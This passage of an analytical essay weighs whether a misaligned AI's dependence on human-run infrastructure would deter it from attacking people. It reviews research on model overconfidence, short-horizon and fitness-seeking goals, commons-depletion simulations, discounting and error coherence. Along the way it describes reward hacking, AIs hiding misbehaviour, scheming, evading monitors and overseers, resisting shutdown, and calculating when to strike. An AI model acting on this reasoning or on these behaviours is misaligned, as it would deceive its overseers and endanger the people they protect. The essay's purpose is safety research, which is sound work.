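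All the models tested were also cautious about losses, which partly made up for their overconfidence. The researchers could measure this caution from the cut-offs. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts a job only when it puts its chance of success above 70%. At exactly 70% it is indifferent, so 0.7 times the weight it gives to gaining a dollar must equal 0.3 times the weight it gives to losing one. It therefore gives losing a dollar about 2.3 times as much weight as gaining one. Such caution would also make a misaligned AI slower to attack, but caution about a dollar in a programming exercise is weak evidence of caution about anything larger.

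In the third experiment, ten models worked on longer, multi-step software repairs. After each step, the researchers asked them to predict their chances of success. All ten were overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

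### Agents that review their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on harder tasks. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 software tasks that require changes to about four files on average. They also had each model estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. One agent, which could read the code but not run it, gave its estimate before the work began. Another gave its estimate after reviewing the finished change. In a further version, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

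| Model | Average estimate before starting | Average estimate on reviewing the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | about 70% | 73% | about 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | about 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 64% | 61% | about 47% | 27% |

The estimates tended to be too high. When the work had failed, 62% of them were 70% or higher, whereas only 11% were below 30% when it had succeeded. In one failed task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, a technical setting it could not look up. An agent that reviewed the finished change found it plausible and gave 82%.

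Reviewing a finished solution did not help the models tell successes from failures. Their discrimination scores were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before starting, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 on review. With only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes, these differences could easily be due to chance. But all the scores are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so a high estimate was a poor guide to whether the work would succeed.

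Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise in Claude Sonnet. The two teams used different models, tasks and prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The fall was as uninformative as the rise, because confidence dropped about as much on successes as on failures. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. So models can also underrate themselves, and an AI that did so would wait when it could have attacked successfully.

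The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, and they were right in 13% of those. When the agents looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. An AI with several copies or rivals to consult would do better to ask each of them to find flaws in its plan than to ask whether it will work, though in this experiment the models were still wrong in most cases where they agreed after looking for bugs.

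### Do newer models or feedback help?

Neither study found steady improvement with newer models. In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before it, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. With the work contracts, the more capable models tended to learn more from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. On the longer repairs, models that reason step by step before answering did no better than models that do not, which surprised the researchers. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern among their three models, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

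Better models than these are now available, and Barkan and colleagues expect that judgement could improve quickly if developers trained for it. They recommend continued testing. They also think overconfidence currently limits the risk from misaligned AI, since an AI that misjudges what it can get away with is more likely to fail or be caught.

Feedback made some models choosier after they failed, as the contracts showed. An outsider can also use a model's record to correct its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a simple formula fitted to how its past estimates had turned out, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to 0.01. Looking for bugs had reduced the gap only to 0.30. But the original estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures, so the correction did little more than replace them with the model's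 usual success rate. There is no record of strikes on human society from which to calculate such a rate or fit a formula.

### From programming tests to running the world's industry

Programming tests leave out much of what would decide whether an AI could survive without people. They involve one agent working on one task for a few minutes or hours, while survival would involve a large population of AI systems and robots over decades, in a world that had just lost its people. A model's tendency to overrate its code is some reason to expect it to overrate larger plans, but nobody has shown that the tendency carries over.

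A dangerous AI might judge its own abilities better than these tests suggest. In the first two experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the models had to predict their success without hidden reasoning, because otherwise they might have solved the task before predicting. An AI considering a strike could spend months working out whether it would survive without people, running simulations and looking for flaws in its plan. It would also be far more capable than the models in these studies.

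These experiments may equally make the problem look easier than it is. Language models have had an enormous amount of training in programming, where results are quick and clear. No AI has seen anyone run a civilisation's industry without people, and much of the knowledge needed to do so is in the heads of workers at particular factories. Success rates in the experiments ranged from about 22% to 50% or higher. The dependence argument only works if an AI can recognise a success chance of perhaps 5%, and the averages in these studies cannot show how well a model would do that.

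In the work contracts, the models' choices closely followed their stated percentages, which suggests that those percentages reflect something that guides their behaviour. But the models had to state an estimate and a decision in the same reply, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree. An agent working on its own for hours may never make an explicit estimate.

People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their own programming tasks, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting their own accuracy on trivia and drawing questions. An AI with ordinary human judgement could still easily misjudge whether it would survive without people, because Cotra and Lee, who both follow the subject closely, disagree by decades about when AI could do so.

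Barkan and colleagues propose a test closer to the dangerous case. Researchers already run exercises in which a model tries to slip harmful code past a monitor. They could ask the model beforehand how likely it is to succeed, and compare its answers with the results. That would measure whether a model can recognise a good opportunity to act against people, although researchers could still repeat the attempt hundreds of times.

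## Would a short-sighted AI care that its infrastructure will fail later?

An AI could judge correctly that it cannot survive without people and attack them anyway, if the machines would stop later than anything it cares about. Myopia can take three forms:

- The AI's goals may end with its current task. If it wants only to pass today's test, next week's power supply is of no interest to it.
- It may discount later outcomes steeply. In the earlier example of monthly rewards, the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 knew exactly when the machines would stop and still attacked.
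- It may care about the future but fail to look ahead. An agent that drains a battery it will need tonight, because it considered only this afternoon, has made a mistake by its own standards.

Better information would correct only the AI that fails to look ahead.

### Why training might produce goals that end with the task

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewards often come at the end of an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode more strictly, as the period whose results training directly pushes a model to care about. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happened after 1 July could have affected the training.

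Training works against a goal that extends past the episode when it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. But a long-term goal may never reduce the model's reward. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants coins in those ten minutes and one that wants as many as possible for all time might collect the same number, and training would not directly favor either. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion.

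People can also easily misjudge where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can, each day, take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that cared only about its own day would always take the 1. When Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020, one common training method produced agents that took the 1. Another method, which in theory ignores later episodes, sometimes produced agents that gave the 10 to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time.

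In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research notes that current models write the expected answers into their code, train on the test data and play down problems in order to score well. He calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", but thinks it increasingly resembles the behaviour of a fitness-seeker, his term for an AI that mainly wants to do well in training and evaluation.

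He expects such motives because they are simple. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published three months earlier, he compares them with scheming, in which an AI seeks reward only as a means to a long-term goal. A schemer must also reason about whether seeking reward is still the best way to reach its goal. If training never uses that reasoning, it might fade and leave an AI that just wants the reward.

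Fitness-seekers can have different horizons. One might want reward only for its current action, another for the current episode, and a third might want developers to keep using it, whatever reward it gets. The third looks furthest ahead and is the hardest to spot. Mallen warns that developers might create it by accident, because training against the misbehaviour they can see favours AIs that hide it. It would have more reason to worry about a power failure, and also more reason to deceive people. Mallen calls his analysis speculative, and an AI with quite different goals might cheat on tests in the same way.

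### Does an AI with a short horizon have a reason to attack?

Heninger's argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but he replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources. He needs this reply because he does not find it obvious that a transformative AI would have long-term goals.

Carlsmith gives a supporting example. Suppose no AI could take over for at least six months. An AI that cares only about its reward on a shorter episode gains nothing by helping to prepare a takeover, and it would have a reason to expose other AIs that were preparing one if doing so earned it reward. Mallen adds that many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy and that their copies would not share a goal. He also expects them to give themselves away, since an AI whose only chance is the current task cannot wait for a better moment.

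How reassuring this is depends on the length of the episode. An AI that expects its reward after building one small training exercise would hardly have time to disempower humanity, Mallen argues, but an AI that treats its whole deployment as one episode might. Carlsmith notes that companies may train AI systems on very long episodes if they want them to do long jobs. Like the five-year planner described earlier, an AI that cared about a year's results would need electricity but not new chips, so Heninger's point about the semiconductor supply chain, perhaps his strongest, would not apply to it.

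An AI with a modest goal might still use force. In *Without specific countermeasures*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra imagines an AI called Alex whose training pushes it to maximise its expected reward, and which knowingly violates people's wishes in order to get more. Mallen has some doubt that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But he thinks a capable enough AI might find taking control a more reliable way to secure its reward than trusting unpredictable people.

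Most harmful acts that would quickly benefit an AI are much smaller. An AI could seize the computers that record its reward, which would hurt its developer but leave the grid intact. It could take over a power company's control computers to finish a job and black out a region. That would be a disaster, but people elsewhere could repair the damage.

Neglect could do more harm than either. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to do well only in ways that someone might check, and he compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. He is writing about safety research, but the same could happen with maintenance. An AI that inspects transformers and is rewarded for punctual, tidy reports could file them without looking hard for cracks. One missed crack matters little, but if copies of the same AI inspected most of a country's transformers, the equipment could decay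 everywhere at once and fail long after the episodes those copies cared about had ended.

An AI with a short horizon might also work for one with a longer horizon. Mallen points out that an AI with ambitious plans could promise others a reward for their help while giving up almost nothing itself. The planning AI's horizon is then the one that matters, and that AI may still have a reason to keep the power on.

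Heninger's reply holds up fairly well for the case where an AI that works on short tasks deliberately tries to kill everyone. It is weaker for AIs that work on year-long tasks, and it does not cover neglect or overuse, which can damage infrastructure even if the AI doesn't want power.

People could restrain a short-sighted AI in other ways. The prospect of a power cut next year will not deter it, but it might respond to an immediate reward. Mallen suggests credibly giving such AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate, and dividing large jobs into small ones so that no single AI has much to gain from subversion. He considers the use of rewards quite speculative and does not expect it to work indefinitely as AI becomes more capable. The AIs' motives could also change if one copy picked up an ambitious goal during a difficult job and spread it to others through shared memory.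 Their dependence on infrastructure might then restrain them again, provided they judged their prospects well.

### Models that share a pasture

Researchers have studied overuse directly by giving several language models a shared resource and watching whether it lasts. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced one such test, GovSim. Depending on the version, the agents fish the same lake, herd sheep on a common pasture, or own factories and must balance production against pollution. They make a choice each month and can talk between choices. A run of the fishing version lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the resource collapses, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

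The pasture holds up to 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare a month, and whatever is left then doubles, up to that limit. Five shepherds could keep 10 sheep each forever, because the 50 hectares left each month would grow back to 100. If each shepherd kept 12 sheep, 40 hectares would be left in the first month and grow to 80. In the second month 20 would be left and grow to 40, and in the third the sheep would eat everything. The pasture would have supplied 160 hectares of grazing in total, compared with 600 over a year with 10 sheep each.

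*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises GovSim as finding that most groups of models failed to preserve their shared resource. One possible reason is that the agents could not predict the long-term effects of what they took. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to address this by telling each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink.

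*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a related simulation in which groups share a pool of money and one agent has more power than the rest. Some models could calculate a sustainable share, but the pool still collapsed. In separate tests of the skills the simulation requires, GPT-4o-mini got this calculation right every time, yet its groups emptied the pool within one or two rounds. The models scored 92% to 96% when they had to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable plan that paid more in total.

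The leading agent's rate of extraction predicted how soon the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.93 between that rate and the pool's survival time across six models. The sample is small, but the pattern bears on the dependence argument, which assumes that an AI will act on what it knows. It also suggests that one powerful agent can ruin a resource that the others would have preserved.

### Models that share an energy reserve

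Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed a commons experiment that more closely resembles dependence on a power supply. Four copies of the same model each play a small electricity producer with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each can charge its own battery, add energy to a shared reserve, switch off some of its own demand or request energy from the reserve. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

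The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. It included a note that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run had 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full. It refills fastest when half full, and once empty it does not refill unless the agents put energy in. The four agents together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. The researchers varied the refill speed so that the reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round. At the slowest speed, the agents needed to cut their combined use by a little under 2 kilowatt-hours a round, or about half a kilowatt-hour each out of the 10 each used at night.

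When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, it stayed at or very close to the half-full level. When it could replace less, every model ran it down. In the harshest case, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and this happened on average between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. The agents suffered the consequences themselves, since more than 93% of the energy shortfall came in the second half of the run.

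The researchers tested whether this was avoidable by calculating what ideal players would do with different discount factors. At 0.95 per round, energy ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as energy now, and even players who cared only about their own supply sustained the reserve. At 0.90 it counts for about 35%, and selfish players ran the reserve down much as the models did. The models' results matched discount factors of roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

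A planner who chose for all four players preserved the reserve even at 0.90. So in these calculations, impatience emptied the reserve only when each player ignored the harm to the others. Mallen's reward-seeking copies would be much like the selfish players, since each copy would care only about its own task. A single AI that bore all the harm itself could be just as impatient and still preserve its supply.

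Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models have an internal discount factor. Weak planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate them. Longer reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, so its problem was probably at least partly a failure to look ahead. GPT and Grok did not improve with longer reasoning, either because they spent it on the wrong things or because a lack of thought was not their problem.

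### Models that pay to avert a disaster

Models do give up immediate gains in some games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below 120, there was a preset probability that a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining money. The group could meet the target if each player paid 2 per round, but on average this left them with more money than paying nothing only if the risk of catastrophe was above 50%.

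Four of the five models tested paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, giving up half their money to prevent a loss at the end. This is the opposite of short-sighted behaviour, but four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could not benefit them. Some of this may come from the wording, which included two hints at an equal split. When the researchers told the models that only their own cash mattered, most paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

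When asked separately, several models correctly picked the strategy with the higher average payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing about the same amount in the game. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default. A similar default might lead an AI to leave infrastructure alone without considering the consequences, but it would not get stronger as the danger grew. The group also could not always rely on it, because mixed groups whose other members gave exactly their fair share often missed the target when one player stopped contributing in the last round.

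The models may have done better here than with the energy reserve because the right payment was easy to find, whereas with the reserve they had to work out a safe amount from a level that changed every round. But the two teams used different models and prompts, which could also explain the difference.

### How patient are language models?

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. A common formula values an amount *A* after *D* days at *A*/(1 + *kD*), so a higher *k* means more impatience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found values of *k* below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a person and at least $67 to a model.

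By this measure, language models look more patient than people, but the result was unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. The researchers then tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline when choosing between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that broke down at longer deadlines.

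Other studies disagree about whether models have a stable attitude to time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted the kind of discounting curve that describes people, and that the fit improved in larger models. It concluded that these models give considerable weight to the future, but its main analysis left out models that gave inconsistent answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not trade off money against delay in an orderly way.

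In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. This is roughly as impatient as a human would be. When asked why it had switched, the model gave inconsistent gaps between the two payments, first one week and then three. It also explained its choice by how humans tend to behave. Its answers may reflect descriptions of human patience in its training text more than any preference that would guide its actions.

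Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift the small model's choices toward the short or long term by altering its internal activity as it ran. One setting multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger alterations made its writing worse. If the technique worked on larger systems, developers could use it to make an AI look further ahead, but a longer horizon also gives a misaligned AI more reason to seek power.

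### How far does a shared reserve resemble a power grid?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this to real infrastructure, describing a fleet of energy-trading or grid-management agents that draw on the same reservoir or transmission line. Each agent's use makes sense for its own task, but their total use can exceed the resource's capacity. As in the simulations, the agents depend on the resource they are wearing out, and each bears only part of the harm.

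The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues differs greatly from a case where an AI loses its own infrastructure, though. When the reserve ran out, the ordinary utility grid supplied the rest. Emptying it lowered an agent's score, but the model behind the agent kept running. A model that knew its own computers would stop might be more careful. The reserve also recovered by itself if its users held back in time, whereas a power grid needs people to repair it. An AI that used electricity sparingly but got rid of the repair crews would still lose its supply.

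The simulation was harsher than reality in another respect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and gradually increasing penalties. Their agents had no such rules and could not talk to one another, while a real grid has operators who can ration power or disconnect a heavy user. None of these experiments gave the models a reason to harm the people who maintain the supply, so they provide evidence about careless overuse by many agents but very little about a planned attack by one.

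## Do AI systems behave more consistently as they grow more capable?

An AI that correctly judges that it needs people has to keep acting on that judgement for as long as it could destroy the infrastructure they maintain. How reliably it does so depends on its coherence, meaning how consistently its choices serve one stable set of goals over time and across attempts. If coherence rises with capability, the systems strong enough to destroy human society will also be the least likely to act against their own judgement. If it does not, a system might become able to black out a continent while still sometimes doing things that make no sense by its own standards.

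In the earlier example, an AI has a small monthly chance of acting against its own judgement. If that chance stays constant, a lapse is almost certain over centuries. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the chance that the AI ever lapses is only about 2.4%. But if the number of such AIs also doubles every year, the expected number of lapses per year stays the same. It would fall only if each AI's chance of lapsing shrank faster than the number of AIs grew.

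Coherence does not correct false beliefs. A more coherent AI that wrongly thinks it can run the power grid alone will act on that mistake more reliably, and it will also be a better attacker.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers gave the same model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

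- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance ÷ error, with both added up over all the questions

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Error-incoherence ranges from 0, where the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, where its mistakes have no pattern.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. The Brier score, a common way to score answers, adds up the squared gaps between the answer and the truth over all the options. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so the average error is 0.8. The model's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one. The bias is the squared distance between that average and the truth, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so error-incoherence, the share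 of the error that comes from variance, is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. The paper's main results use a related measure built on logarithms, but the general pattern was the same with the Brier score.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions
- MMLU, a test of general knowledge
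- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals

The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets of examples and making three attempts with each. The models they tested were leading ones in the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

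### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every setting the researchers tried. When they sorted questions by how long the models spent on them, error-incoherence rose with length. But the questions that take longest also tend to be the hardest, so the researchers then compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

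A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that it gives the model more room to go back and correct mistakes. So higher error-incoherence goes with attempts that run long on their own, perhaps because the model has lost track of the problem.

A critic on the LessWrong forum offered another explanation for the comparison within questions. A short chain of plausible reasoning might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain could support any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions, and the experiment would show little about the models. Another reader thought the main result almost obvious, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason for difficulty alone to give a wrong goal more influence.

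Both objections are reasonable, and the paper does not claim to know the mechanism, but the pattern matters for the dependence argument whatever causes it. Working out whether an AI could survive without people takes long and difficult reasoning. If the pattern carries over, an AI that returned to the question many times would reach different answers. As in the earlier illustration of 100 independent estimates, one estimate of its chances might be high enough to lead it to strike.

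### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

The results for model size are mixed. The Qwen3 models share one design and come in several sizes, so they allow a fairly clean comparison. Larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on all the questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

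In a second experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model learned to predict the next step, then followed its own predictions. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over a long sequence of actions. An AI like this might have the goal of keeping its power supply and still damage it by acting inconsistently over time.

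The paper also reports a survey, first published in 2023, in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. The survey had only 14 participants, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM disputes the paper's emphasis. He reads most of the experiments on model size as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He also objects to the optimiser experiment, because the small models missed the target through lack of skill, with no sign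 that they were aiming at a different target, as a misaligned AI would be.

His reading of the size results is about as defensible as the paper's, and both are compatible with the weaker claim that making models bigger does not reliably make their errors more consistent. To argue from dependence that the most capable systems will hold back because they are capable, one needs evidence of a clear upward trend in coherence, and these experiments do not show one.

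### Can an AI average its errors away?

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. When they averaged *E* answers, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias did not change. Suppose variance makes up 0.6 of a total error of 1.0. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 0.06 and leave the bias at 0.4, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to about 13%.

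Before acting on a plan to get rid of people, an AI could use this method by working through the plan 30 times and combining the results. This would remove most of the effect of an occasional wild estimate, but, as with the pooled estimates described earlier, it would not remove an error that all the attempts shared.

Averaging over many attempts also works poorly once an AI starts acting because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent usually cannot reset the real world and try again. An AI that opens the wrong circuit breaker, for example, cannot average that action with 29 other attempts. They expect other kinds of error correction to help, and an agent that checked each step before taking it would presumably make fewer mistakes.

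### Accidents instead of takeovers

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. On their blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. AI agents have already caused small-scale accidents, such as when a coding tool wiped a company's database.

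If the forecast is right, a deliberate takeover becomes less likely, as the optimists argue, though for a different reason from theirs. But the AI in the power plant has no plan that the risk of losing electricity could deter, so it may still lose its supply even if it values it a great deal.

All the tasks in the study had clear right answers, so the researchers did not think the models had learned from a badly chosen target. The forecast may not hold where developers do train a system towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that this error will come to dominate as the other errors shrink towards zero, and that a capable AI would then pursue that goal consistently. They conclude that work on badly specified goals, and on systems that exploit flaws in how people score them, deserves relatively more attention.

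The researchers also have a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model produces its text or actions one step at a time, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that work this way would steadily pursue one fixed goal. RobertM calls this argument vacuous and quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5 that only a vanishingly small fraction would write grammatical English either, yet language models do, because training is a highly directed search. A member of the research team accepted the reply and called it the point of the argument, since developers have to work hard for nearly every interesting property.

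AI companies are working hard on systems that can finish long and difficult jobs. The same team member replied that their effort goes into reducing the total error, and that little of it goes into changing how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. That seems right about current training, but it gives either side only limited reassurance. If a company reduces errors to almost nothing, it may matter little in most jobs whether the remaining ones are scattered, but it would still matter where a single error could be irreversible.

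### What does the measure leave out?

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence". He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its total error is only about 0.001, but almost all of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 99.9%. He asks why anyone should believe such a model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Conversely, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

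The Brier example shows that this is not limited to extreme cases. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability *p*, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 − *p*. A model that fails 40% of the time scores 0.6, and one that fails 1% of the time scores 0.99. On such questions, error-incoherence rises as the model becomes more reliable. This effect cannot easily explain the result for longer reasoning, since the two halves of each question's attempts were about equally accurate, but it does make comparisons between weaker and stronger models hard to interpret.

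Another reader pointed out that a good player sometimes has to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors the best strategy is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent from game to game. An AI trying to evade its overseers might vary its methods for the same reason while pursuing a fixed goal.

One of the paper's authors replied on behalf of the team, agreed with some of the criticism and said that the word had caused confusion. The author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The study had not measured how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt point the same way, both of which also bear on coherence. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

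The team then revised both texts. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". The blog post used to say that scale does not imply "supercoherence", and now makes the narrower claim that scale does not imply more coherent errors. The heading for its second finding now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. The forecast of accidents remains, but is now presented as a single piece of evidence.

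RobertM also argues that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well until a good moment to act against people. The team member who defended the theoretical argument replied that a schemer fits the framework as almost pure bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true only once the schemer has acted. RobertM answers that a schemer would look friendly but "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it, so low bias on today's tests cannot rule one out.

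A different reader defended the value of the evidence with an argument about stability. A system that picks a goal at random and then pursues it competently has to retain that goal and its plans from one day to the next. If it loses track of them, it picks another goal and gets little done. On this view, a system with scattered errors is unlikely to be very good at pursuing wrong goals, so a finding of high variance and low bias is some evidence against the scenario people fear most. The reader thought the direction of this evidence was clear but was unsure of its strength.

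### One goal or many parts

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of coherence, which another commenter on RobertM's post distinguished. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to organise many actions towards some task. *Relative coherence* is how well a system uses its parts compared with how well it could use them. Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, so it has more absolute coherence. But the commenter thinks it has less relative coherence, because its teams get in each other's way more than the founders did.

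An AI needs absolute coherence to destroy human society. For its dependence on that society to restrain it, it needs something closer to relative coherence, because a single part that ignores the judgement of the rest could be enough to cause the disaster. Similarly, a large company can build excellent products and still have a department that breaks something the whole company relies on. So as absolute coherence grows, the danger increases, but the restraint does not necessarily get stronger.

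Another critic argues that Hägele and colleagues merged at least three kinds of failure into one number. An agent may receive important information early and lose track of it over thousands of words of later work. It may never look for information it could have got by asking one question. Or it may have the information, understand it and still act harmfully because its values are wrong for that situation. At a power company, for example, the first agent would forget a warning that a line supplies a hospital, the second would never check what the line supplies, and the third would disconnect the line even though it knew about the hospital.

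The critic proposes a way to sort failures that researchers have already recorded. If an agent had only forgotten a piece of information, repeating it just before the decision should lead the agent to act correctly. If the agent had failed to look for information, giving it a way to request more should improve its behaviour. Failures that persist after both changes probably come from the agent's values. The critic expects forgetting to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but has not run the test. If this is correct, ordinary engineering, such as reminding a grid-management agent what its actions will affect, could reduce many of the lapses that worry critics of the dependence argument.

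### Do models want to keep running?

Dependence on infrastructure can restrain an AI only if the AI wants to keep running or has goals that require it to. The study's safety questions included some about self-preservation, and when asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

They also removed the multiple-choice options from the safety questions and let the models answer freely. Bias can't be measured in that format because no answer counts as correct, so the researchers used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the lists were spread. Answers varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Some of this variation could be in wording, because two answers that express the same attitude in different words can still get different numbers.

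On multiple-choice questions about survival instinct, Claude Opus 4 was no more consistent than the smaller Sonnet 4, and its error-incoherence was higher. RobertM mentions this as an exception to the general pattern, and one comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

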